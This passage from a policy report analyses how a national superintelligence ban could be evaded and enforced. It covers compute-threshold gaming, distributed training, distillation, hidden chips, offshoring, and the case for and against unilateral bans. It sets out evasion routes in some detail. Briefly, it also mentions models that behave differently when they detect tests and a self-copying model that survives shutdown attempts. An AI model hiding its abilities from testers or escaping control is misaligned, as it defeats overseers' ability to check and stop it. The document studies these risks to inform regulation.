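Existing models may already be close to meeting Barnett's definition. Anthropic has handed a quarter of its AI research to its models, which might count as substantial help toward building a more dangerous model. AISI's finding that people still set the priorities is some evidence against this, but that evidence would weaken as companies delegated more decisions.

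Barnett suggests that if a dangerous model existed, inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or verify that chips ran only approved models. An approved list would be better for privacy, because inspectors would not need to read anyone's requests. But a hospital or bank could not use its own adapted version of a model until officials had tested it. If neither method worked, the last resort would be to switch off the chips, which would also end the economic benefits of safe models.

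Barnett also lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that could make restraint harder. A hospital that had organized its work around one model for five years would struggle to give it up at short notice, and officials might hesitate to demand that. Legislators could prepare by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a tested fallback, such as an older, weaker model, and to be able to switch to it within days.

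## Evading the ban at home

Officials can switch off only the chips they know about, and a developer who wanted to continue under a ban would try to hide some or stay within the letter of the law. Tax lawyers call legal ways of owing less tax avoidance and criminal ways evasion, and a developer could get around a superintelligence ban by either route. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 operations has obeyed the compute limit in the Sanders–Casar pause, while one who hides chips from inspectors has broken the law.

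| Way around the law | What it defeats | Cost to the evader | Legal answer | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a threshold | Compute thresholds | Almost none | Reports and tests below the limit | Paperwork for harmless models |
| Dividing a run among companies or cloud providers | Developers' and providers' reports | Low | Adding up related runs | More customers on file |
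| Spreading a run over many small sites | The chip register | About three times as much hardware | Memory limits, chip tracking, rewards for insiders | Some small laboratories must register |
| Post-training or longer inference | Limits on the original training | Low | A running total and tests of ability | Limits on updating ordinary products |
| Copying a stronger model | Compute thresholds | Low, given access to the model | Limits on mass copying | Closer watch on customers |
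| Using unregistered chips | The register and inspections | Moderate | Buybacks and fewer sales to small buyers | Less freedom to own chips |
| Calling general work specialized | Exemptions | Low until an audit | Checks of the data and the finished model | Slower approvals |
| Hiding results from testers | Capability tests | Low, if the staff keep quiet | A ban on rigging tests, and surprise tests | Officials inside working products |

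### Thresholds and divided runs

Companies often stop just short of a legal threshold. In 2016 the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed that unusually many French firms had 49 employees, because many extra rules apply from 50. AI developers could similarly keep their training runs just under a compute limit. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this by setting its limit below the level MIRI considers dangerous and monitoring smaller runs as well. Congress could likewise require reports and tests for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. This would burden few developers, since Scher and colleagues count only 50 to 100 models worldwide above 10^24 operations in mid-2025.

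The law must also prevent developers from choosing a counting method that understates their computation. If it converted all operations to their 16-bit equivalent, a run of 1.8 × 10^25 8-bit operations would count as 9 × 10^24 and escape the pause. Scher and colleagues would use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations, which would place no extra burden on honest developers.

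Several companies could also train the same model in turn. If three of them each added 4 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, though no single company had crossed the line. European guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies that each added 30% could therefore nearly double the total without any of them counting as its provider. A ban should instead count every operation that went into a model, whoever performed it. American securities law similarly treats investors who act together as one person once their combined stake in a company passes 5%. A small firm that adapts someone else's model would need to know how many operations had already gone into it, so the law should let the firm rely on the original developer's published figure.

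A single developer can also split its work among cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting large cash deposits to avoid a bank report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler paid a casino debt with checks from several banks, each for less than the $10,000 that triggered a report. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, and an AI law could leave it out from the start.

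Splitting a training run across providers is harder to detect than to outlaw. A reporting threshold of 50,000 chip-days would catch a run of 10^25 operations at one provider, but a developer who divided it evenly among ten would use only about 5,800 chip-days at each. To catch that, the threshold would have to fall to around 5,000, low enough to include small companies and university departments, and an agency would have to combine the reports. The agency would also have to know which customers were training models. According to the same paper, this defense "collapses" if customers can disguise training as other work.

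Sanders and Casar would punish attempts to "violate or circumvent" the ban, which plainly covers deliberate splitting of work. It might also cover a company that stops at 9 × 10^24 on purpose. Congress should define circumvention as dividing, concealing or mislabeling work, and state that staying below a limit is legal. Scher and colleagues would go further and have officials assume that any unauthorized training above their limits aims at superintelligence. That assumption works for an order to stop, but it would probably fail in an American criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

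### How far distributed training has come

Distributed training is the most serious technical challenge to a chip register because it lets many small sites do the work of one large data center. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send much less data than ordinary training requires. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a single developer linking several clusters and a community of volunteers contributing their own chips. Both make a training run harder for officials to detect and shut down, since no single building contains it.

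The largest public example so far is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet. Training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That is about half of MIRI's limit and 5% of the Sanders–Casar threshold. The model matched the quality of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In November 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect finished a model with 10 billion parameters in a similar way, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. The record therefore grew eightfold in about sixteen months. At that rate it would reach 10^25 operations in early 2028, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

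Rahman, who works at MIRI, thinks a determined evader could already do much more. He built a simulator to estimate the cost of a run lasting up to two years, with every site below MIRI's registration limit and using an ordinary internet connection.

| Operations | Cost of the hardware | Equivalent run in an efficient data center |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
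| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The simulated run in the top row slightly overshoots its target. In the other two rows, the evader gets a worse model than the raw total suggests, partly because each small site has too little memory for a large model. Rahman estimates that distributing a run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much as running it at one site. That would not deter a wealthy evader, but at 10^26 operations the cost rises more than a hundredfold for a model only about three times better by this measure.

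These figures are extrapolations. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters, and he assumes that the evader has enough good training data. He is confident that distributed runs can cross the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the exact numbers above 10^26. The middle row matters most to lawmakers, because many companies and some individuals can afford $31 million.

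A ban also changes how long a secret run is worth continuing. In a free market, a slow run soon loses to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. If these improve at yearly rates of g_H, g_S and g_I, expressed as natural logarithms, the longest worthwhile run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

With recent growth, this gives 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) years, or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that restrictions would slow the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years. A successful ban would therefore make slow, small-scale evasion more attractive. But a longer run gives investigators more time to find it. If they had a 5% chance of finding a run each month, they would catch 26% of six-month runs and 71% of two-year runs (1 − 0.95^24).

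MIRI's draft would make a distributed run illegal however small its sites were. It counts chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster wherever they are, and it bars anyone from splitting up or moving chips to avoid registration. The state would still have to find the chips. Rahman rates the available tools for doing so by how well they would work against private evaders and how much they would burden everyone else.

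He rejects limits on internet speed, which would work but place an extreme burden on the public. He also rejects monitoring internet traffic, because it is encrypted and an evader could easily make it look ordinary. He rates whistleblower programs and a chip register with location checks highest. An evader using many sites needs many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them might talk. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports, and he suggests a parallel program for illegal training. He gives short-notice inspections a middling rating. One discovered site can lead inspectors to the others, but a training run can survive the loss of a few sites, so inspectors should visit all the suspected ones at once.

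Rahman also proposes registering any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow, and MIRI's draft now includes this rule. The limit restricts the size of the model each site can hold. An evader then has to train a small model for much longer to get the same performance, as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also notes. According to Rahman, the rule would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit, so the rule would cost legitimate users less than many other measures.

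### Gaining ability outside the counted training

Post-training can make a model much more capable with few operations, so MIRI's draft limits it separately. But the limit applies to each run, so a developer could put one model through ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations, nine times the limit in total, without any run breaking it. A running total for each model would fix this. A company that updates a popular assistant every month might eventually use up its allowance, so officials would need a way to grant more for changes that don't add dangerous abilities.

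Engineers might also build models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, or chips that can run models but not train them efficiently. Barnett and colleagues gave the models their lowest grade for readiness and the chips a middle grade. The chips look more useful for a ban, because hospitals and banks could own them without worrying inspectors much. Universities would lose more than hospitals and banks, since their researchers also need to train models.

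Limits on training don't restrict how long a model can reason during inference. If the 100-billion-parameter model from the opening calculations reasons for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, a single chip takes about 50 seconds to produce an answer instead of half a second. The extra time matters little for one question, but running thousands of agents this way around the clock would be expensive. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might therefore be possible only on large clusters, which the state would already be monitoring. The law could also require testers to give a model as much time and as many tools as a determined user would, so that they don't approve a model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for an hour.

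Copying ability from a stronger model, which engineers call distillation, means training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1 model. The copy scored 73% on a difficult mathematics competition, while the same small model scored 47% after extensive reinforcement learning of its own. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the company went through them twice, the training took about

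6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 8 × 10^9 = 1.5 × 10^21 operations,

less than a sixth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The evader needs only access to a stronger model, which most people can buy.

A law could add the stronger model's training compute to the copy's total, but this would cover far too much. The web is full of AI-written text, so almost any new language model learns a little from larger ones. Restricting deliberate, large-scale copying would make more sense. In August 2026 Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced a bill against such copying, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (govinfo, 2026), but it targets foreign adversaries who extract technical features from closed American models. A domestic ban would also have to cover American customers, and companies that distill their own models. Providers would have to watch for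 customers who collect answers in bulk, including many legitimate researchers.

### Hidden chips, false labels and rigged tests

Chips that people bought before the law took effect may never appear on a register. Rahman notes that an evader could also combine them with registered chips, so that officials see only part of a run. New location checks would not help with most of these older chips. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centers. That would stop the problem from growing, but small buyers would depend more on a few cloud companies.

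A buyback could shrink the existing stock of chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, buying 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million, and used ones should be cheaper. Honest owners would be the most likely to sell, so a buyback would mainly reduce the number of chips that an evader could buy secondhand.

Electricity use is another clue. The server ratings in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* imply that 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 17 average American homes. That would stand out in a house but not in a workshop or a restaurant. Widespread monitoring would also raise privacy problems. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that collecting residents' electricity readings every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. An AI agency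 would be looking for crimes, so it would probably need a warrant to examine a particular customer's readings.

Developers could use false labels to exploit the exemptions that make a ban tolerable. They might describe a general model as a medical one, or training as inference. Labels can also trigger stricter rules. President Biden's executive order required reports on models trained mainly on biological data from 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. A medical model would lose its exemption if officials tested it and found general abilities. Honest developers could then lose an expensive model through bad luck, so they could reasonably ask for interim tests that would let them stop early.

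To catch training disguised as inference, officials can measure what the chips are doing. If the evader is a cloud customer, the cloud provider can take these measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* concludes that chips owned by the evader need built-in protection against false readings. The paper suggests that one monitoring method can probably cover both cases, because training needs a lot of energy whatever the software looks like.

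Hiding results from testers has a close precedent in the car industry. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had caught the company by measuring exhaust on the road. The US Clean Air Act already banned such "defeat devices", so prosecutors did not need a new law. An AI law could similarly forbid developers to train a model to behave differently when it detects a test, and let officials test models in ordinary use without warning. Those tests would need safeguards for users' conversations. They would also be less conclusive than exhaust measurements, because a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

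### Leaked weights and failures that last

Evasion that starts with copied model weights is the hardest to undo. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate. Someone who obtains leaked weights gets the benefit of a large training run without owning a large cluster, so the chip register does not help to find them.

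The law can punish the theft of model weights and require companies to guard them. Barnett and colleagues gave weight security only a middle grade for readiness, but saw no technical obstacle to limiting open releases. Such limits would hurt universities and small companies that depend on open-weight models. If a leak reaches only a few people, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to contain it, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy. A developer could also secretly extract its own model from a secure facility more easily than an outsider could.

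*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could end a government's ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. These matter most to a domestic enforcer:

| Failure | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators fool the monitors on known chips | Reversible | Officials can demand full access or switch the chips off |
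| The state loses track of existing chips | Difficult | Hidden sites take great political effort to find, and widely scattered chips may be lost for good |
| Distributed training becomes good enough | Difficult | The state must watch smaller clusters or rely on intelligence work |
| Limits on research fail | Difficult | Researchers can move somewhere that officials cannot monitor |
| Algorithms improve or a new approach appears | Almost impossible | Small, unmonitored clusters become sufficient |
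| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Nobody can verify that every copy is gone |

Barnett thinks excessive company influence and weak enforcement are also reversible, since a later government can change both. The worst case would be a model that can copy itself to new computers without human help. He cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses against such a model, and he doubts even these would be enough.

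The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and some depend on what would be reversed. Distributed training gets a milder rating than algorithmic progress, although both consist largely of published ideas that nobody can withdraw. The difference makes sense only if the state can still control the chips that distributed training needs. Barnett says that nobody knows in advance where the points of no return are, and therefore recommends acting early. An enforcer with a limited budget can still use the ranking to set priorities. The enforcer should spend first on preventing dangerous training and theft of weights, and can tolerate more mistakes in monitoring declared data centers because it can correct those later.

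### Three kinds of evader

Scher considers three kinds of actor that might break limits on research: established AI companies, researchers with few resources, and secret national projects. In an analysis of one country's law, hidden private projects can replace the third kind, because a ban would have to deal with the state's own programs by other means.

| Evader | Likely methods | Main weakness | Probable result |
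|---|---|---|---|
| Large known company | Threshold gaming, post-training, hidden test results | Visible chips and thousands of staff | The ban stops large runs but only slows other work |
| Small ideological group | Open-weight models and volunteers' chips | Little money and a wish for publicity | The ban slows it and misses small experiments |
| Hidden, well-funded project | Unregistered chips at many sites | Purchases, staff and time | The ban slows it but may miss it |

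**A large known company** would struggle to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors would know where its data centers are, and its managers could go to prison. Scher expects such companies to be generally law-abiding, so they would probably look for gaps in the rules instead of building secret sites. Their best options would be to train a model just under the threshold, do another round of post-training, or have their existing models do research. The ban would therefore stop their largest projects quite reliably, but they could keep making progress if it covered only large training runs.

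**A small ideological group** might believe that a ban would leave AI in the hands of a few powerful organizations. That concern already motivates some lawful research. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents its method as a way to attack the concentration of computing power "directly", so that networks of smaller actors can train capable models. Kryś and colleagues also list a less dangerous concentration of power as a possible benefit of decentralized AI. Some people with these views might see breaking the ban as a public service.

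Such a group would be poor at secrecy. Scher notes that people who act on principle may publish their findings or organize events, and that volunteers are hard to recruit without telling strangers about the project. By Rahman's estimate, the group could buy enough hardware for 10^24 operations with $1.6 million, but hardware for ten times as many operations would cost almost twenty times as much. The ban would keep the group well behind the leading companies unless it obtained leaked weights or discovered a much cheaper way to build AI. Scher thinks researchers with few resources could contribute mainly through such a discovery, if at all. A chip register would not detect that work.

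Enforcers worry most about **a hidden, well-funded project**. Suppose a billionaire secretly spends $100 million on chips, staff and buildings. By Rahman's figures, that is slightly more than enough for a distributed run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, and no site would have to appear on the register. The project is most likely to be discovered through its purchases or its people. If each person who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a team of 15 has a 26% chance of exposure, and a team of 150 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150). A loyal team would be less likely to be exposed, but forcing the evader to run more sites still helps, because more sites need more people.

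Secret projects could become harder to detect once AI can do the work of researchers and technicians, because fewer people would be able to inform on them. For now, the ban would probably deter most such projects and delay the rest, but nobody could be confident that the authorities had found them all.

### Whether imperfect enforcement is useless

Sceptics argue that these gaps make the effort pointless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing, which Mueller calls unrealistic at best. The paper supports chip controls for some purposes, but warns that large training runs could stop being easy to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

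If the ban's sponsors are right, a single successful evader could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so imperfect enforcement would mostly delay it. The usual reply to concerns about evasion is that laws against theft and tax fraud are useful even though people break them. That comparison is weaker for superintelligence because a country can survive many thefts.

Even a leaky ban could delay superintelligence considerably. Suppose that without a ban there is a 30% chance each year that somebody in the country builds a superintelligence, and that a leaky ban cuts this to 5%. The chance that somebody has built one then passes 50% after about two years without the ban and after about 13 years with it. These percentages are only illustrations, but such a reduction might come about if a ban cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, which Scher estimates it could. Most of that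 effect would come from investors and employees leaving the field, which would not require the state to catch every evader.

Critics could answer that the careful developers would be the ones who leave. A ban might close laboratories with safety teams while people who ignore both the risks and the law keep working. That is a real drawback and one reason to keep safety research legal. But the remaining developers would have less money, fewer experts and worse hardware, and they could not openly sell what they made.

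The length of the delay depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. By Rahman's figures, hiding a run of 10^26 operations costs $3.8 billion today, while hiding one of 2 × 10^25 costs about $91 million. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the cheaper run will be as good as today's expensive one after a year. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth, the same gain would take about three to ten years, depending on how much progress slowed. A ban that drives away investors and researchers could therefore delay a hidden project for years, even if some chips are missing from the register, as long as better methods do not keep arriving from abroad.

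## Moving the work abroad

A national ban binds only one country, so better methods or a finished superintelligence could still come from abroad. This is the most common objection to such bans, and it covers three situations.

| Situation | Sanders–Casar bill | British draft | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company moves all its work abroad | Probably not covered after the move | Legal | Staff and know-how can leave |
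| A company stays and rents foreign chips | Probably covered, because the developers are in the United States | Covered if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain | Inspectors cannot enter the foreign data center |
| A foreign developer works independently | Not covered unless it deploys the system in the United States | Not covered | Only trade, money and diplomacy can influence the developer |

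### A company that leaves

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The summary from Sanders and Casar forbids any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence and does not mention conduct abroad. Under that wording, an American who did the same work in Toronto would probably commit no crime. Prosecutors could cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which relaxed the presumption for crimes against the government itself, but developing superintelligence is not obviously a crime of that kind.

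Congress could remove any doubt about whether the ban covers Americans working abroad by adding one sentence to the law. The federal law against biological weapons expressly covers offenses that Americans commit anywhere in the world, and a superintelligence law could copy that wording. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court held that citizens owe duties to their country wherever they live, and it upheld fines on an American living in France who had ignored an order to come home and testify.

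Such a clause would bind only part of a typical laboratory. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, who could legally continue the work after going home. A company could also set up a foreign subsidiary, which the law would normally treat as foreign. The American embargo on Cuba deals with this by covering foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other governments have resented this coverage, and some have forbidden their companies to comply.

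Arresting people who moved abroad would be even harder. Most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that both countries punish, so a host country without a ban would not normally hand anyone over. The engineers would still risk arrest whenever they visited the United States. That risk would deter many people with families there, but not someone who expected to finish a superintelligence within two years.

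The company would also want to take its model with it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A ban would need a similar rule with a lower threshold, and the rule should explicitly cover copies made abroad. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), a patent case, Microsoft had sent master copies of Windows abroad, where manufacturers copied them onto computers. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied those later copies from the United States.

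Under ControlAI's draft British bill, nobody would commit an offense solely through activities "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". The offenses would take effect three months after the bill became law, and a laboratory could use that time to move to California. Parliament could extend the ban to British nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does for chemical weapons.

### Renting foreign chips

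A company may prefer to keep its staff at home and send only the computation abroad. Suppose its engineers in San Francisco rent 2,900 H100s in Malaysia for 100 days, enough for 10^25 operations. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the company would pay about $14 million.

An American court would have to decide where the development took place, and *Morrison* shows how prosecutors could lose on that question. Part of the alleged fraud in that case happened in Florida, but the Court applied the statute according to where people bought and sold the shares, which was in Australia. A defense lawyer could similarly argue that a compute threshold applies according to where the chips are. The better reading is that engineers develop a model where they design it and direct its training, but Congress should specify that operations count toward the threshold wherever the chips perform them.

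The British draft handles this better. It covers a project if a "substantial part" of the work happens in Britain, whether that part is technical work, computation, operations or organization. Google DeepMind is based in London and can use Google's chips in other countries. The draft would cover its London researchers if they did a substantial part of the technical work, even if every chip was in Iowa. It also covers a foreign company that rents British chips. Executives in California could commit the offense too, because the draft applies to anyone who "directs, controls or materially influences" work in Britain, and a court could consider who approved the funding. But the draft does not define "substantial", so a company that kept 50 of its 500 researchers in London could argue that their share was too small.

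Detecting work moved abroad is harder than outlawing it, because British or American inspectors have no right to enter a data center in Malaysia. However, American companies own many of the world's large cloud data centers, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 already requires American providers to hand over customer data they store abroad. Congress could also require them to identify their customers at those sites. For foreign-owned clouds, the law could require domestic developers to report any large purchase of foreign computing power. A company that hid a $14 million payment would also have to falsify its accounts, a crime prosecutors know how to prove.

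### A developer with no ties to the country

Neither bill makes it a crime for a foreign company to build a superintelligence with its own staff and chips. The U.S. government can still restrict what the company gets from abroad, starting with chips. American export controls can apply even to chips made in Taiwan, if the manufacturer uses American technology. Sanders's data center moratorium, a separate U.S. Senate bill, would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those it demands from Congress. Those laws would have to provide for government review of AI products, share the profits with workers and create union jobs at data centers. Few countries could qualify, so the bill would cut off allies that might be willing to ban superintelligence. A narrower rule could allow chip sales to any country that adopted a comparable ban and let inspectors check compliance.

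Other bills would restrict exports to particular rivals. The bipartisan *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), for example, refers to "Covered High-Risk Actors" in its full title. This approach protects an American lead but does not stop a friendly country from hosting companies that leave the United States.

Know-how is harder to control. Export rules can stop a company from sending unpublished training methods to a foreign laboratory, or from sharing them with some foreign employees in the United States. But the rules generally exempt published information, so foreign developers could keep reading American papers unless the ban also restricted publication.

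Congress can more easily stop Americans from helping in person. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, and American equipment makers pulled staff out of a leading Chinese factory within days. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials control what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Congress could add superintelligence to that list.

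Governments can also restrict funding for work abroad. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the Sanders–Casar pause. The Sanders–Casar bill could go further because, according to Reason, its offenses include funding a system with a precursor trait. An investor in New York who financed a laboratory in Paris would be acting inside the United States, so the presumption against applying laws abroad might not protect them. The British draft has no equivalent, but the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 already makes it a crime to help a foreigner develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons overseas, and Parliament could extend it to superintelligence.

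The remaining option is to regulate foreign companies that want access to a country's customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) hoped for a similar "London Effect", in which foreign companies adopt British rules. They also proposed covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Similarly, in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers accused of conspiring to affect the American insurance market.

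Market access gives a government some influence over companies that want its customers. It gives much less over a military program, or over a company that plans to use a superintelligence itself instead of selling it. Caputo and colleagues also warn against asserting too much power abroad and would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. That would work between two countries with similar bans, but a country without a ban could not give such assurances.

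### How large the American lead is

The United States has more influence over foreign developers than any other country because it has most of the chips. Barnett reports that the majority are in American data centers, though the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, puts the American share of computing performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Its data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be rather different.

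The American lead in models is harder to measure. Roll Call reported that Trump told the United Nations the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", though he has an interest in saying so. Comparisons of public models would understate the lead, because the top American companies have stronger models they have not released.

It matters for the ban whether the American lead over China is longer than the proposed pause. The Department of Homeland Security, assembled largely from existing agencies, took about three months to start operating after Congress created it in 2002. A new AI department would probably need longer to become fully staffed. If the lead were shorter than that and Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would catch up with the best American models before the pause ended.

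Whether they would keep up their pace is less certain. Some of their progress may come from their own research, and some from copying methods and training on the answers of American models. If copying explains much of it, they would slow down once the leaders stopped. It is hard to tell which source of progress matters more while the leaders are still advancing.

### The case for acting alone

Supporters mostly present a national ban as the first step toward an international one. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel conceded that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but argued that it would force the government to confront the threat. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposed banning development on British soil and then building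 a coalition of states, arguing that no government benefits from a technology that would take away its power.

Both proposals would make their governments pursue that coalition. Roll Call reports that the American AI department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements. ControlAI's draft would require Britain to convene or co-convene ministerial meetings at least twice a year and publish its negotiating objectives. ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons.

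Countries have led by example before. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1977 Congress forbade American companies to bribe foreign officials, while competitors from some countries could still deduct bribes from their taxes. American companies complained and the US government lobbied for a common rule, but the international convention wasn't signed until 1997. A twenty-year delay would be far too long if superintelligence is only a few years away.

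An American ban could also directly change the race with China. Chinese developers would no longer have a leader to copy or fear, and the United States could offer chips to countries that joined the ban and deny them to others. The influence that chips provide would fade as China made more of its own, which is an argument for using it early.

### The case against

Opponents reply that the country with the ban would lose out to other countries. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called the Sanders-Casar AI ban "a profound mistake" in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), and listed medical breakthroughs and higher productivity among the benefits at risk. The Texas Association of Business objected in *Fear is not a policy framework* (2026) that Sanders's moratorium on data centers "hands the future to China". Losing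 sales and industrial leadership would do real harm, but neither statement addresses the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence.

Some people who take the danger seriously raise an objection that is harder to answer. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to stop AI development, warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and argues that restraint has to be global. The developers who continue might be less careful than those who stopped. The country with the ban would also have fewer experts who understand the newest systems. It would have less to bargain with, because it could no longer offer to stop if another country did the same.

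Sanders's moratorium bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown if others did the same. Their statements support a treaty much more than a ban by one country, though someone has to make the first offer.

Diplomatic conditions in September 2026 were mixed. All G20 members had just endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast. The Sanders–Casar department conflicts with that advice, while ControlAI's draft partly avoids that conflict by giving its powers to the Home Secretary. Later that month, President Xi visited Washington, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

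Congress could reduce the disadvantage of acting before other countries by making the ban conditional. A 1992 law paused American nuclear tests and prohibited them after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. A superintelligence law could similarly lift the ban if a rival passed a stated level of AI development and refused inspections. Seismic instruments can detect nuclear tests from thousands of kilometers away, but a president might have only an intelligence report about a secret training run, and could exaggerate it to end the ban.

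### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to two numbers. Suppose developers in the country considering a ban would cause a disaster with probability d if they built superintelligence first, and foreign developers would do so with probability D. Suppose also that, under the ban, a share s of the home developers' chance of being first passes to the foreign ones. The ban then reduces the risk of disaster if

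s × D < d, which means s < d / D.

| Belief about the danger | d | D | The ban reduces the risk if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control a superintelligence | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Foreign developers are twice as dangerous | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Foreign developers are ten times as dangerous | 4% | 40% | 10% |

Browne and Sobel's view is close to the top row, where the danger is the same whoever builds the system and the ban helps unless foreign developers make up for all the work that stops. The view of people who trust American companies much more than Chinese ones is close to the bottom row, where the ban does harm if even a fifth of the chance passes to China. If the ban persuaded rivals to slow down too, s could be negative, and the ban would help under any of these beliefs.

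The calculation covers only disasters. Someone who thinks superintelligence is controllable will also care which government controls it, and may accept a higher risk of disaster to keep it from the Chinese government. Someone who expects safety research to succeed will value the delay itself, even if a foreign developer eventually builds superintelligence.

### An American ban and a British one

The same law would have very different effects in the two countries. An American ban would stop most of the world's leading developers. Companies that wanted to leave would need another country with enough electricity and data centers, and Washington could use chip controls to deny them new hardware. The potential benefit is therefore large, but so is the loss if China takes the lead.

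Little frontier training takes place in Britain, so a British ban would directly prevent few projects and sacrifice little competitive advantage. Its largest effect would probably be on Google DeepMind, which could move the affected researchers to Google's offices in California. Britain also has no comparable control over the chip supply. The ban would work mainly by setting an example for other countries, with help from Britain's AI Security Institute and its G20 presidency in 2027.

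Britain is therefore more likely to face a superintelligence built abroad than one built at home. ControlAI's draft bill would give the government six months from the bill becoming law to prepare plans for this. The plans would have to cover the armed forces, essential infrastructure, and cooperation with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This requirement would be useful even if no other country followed Britain's example.
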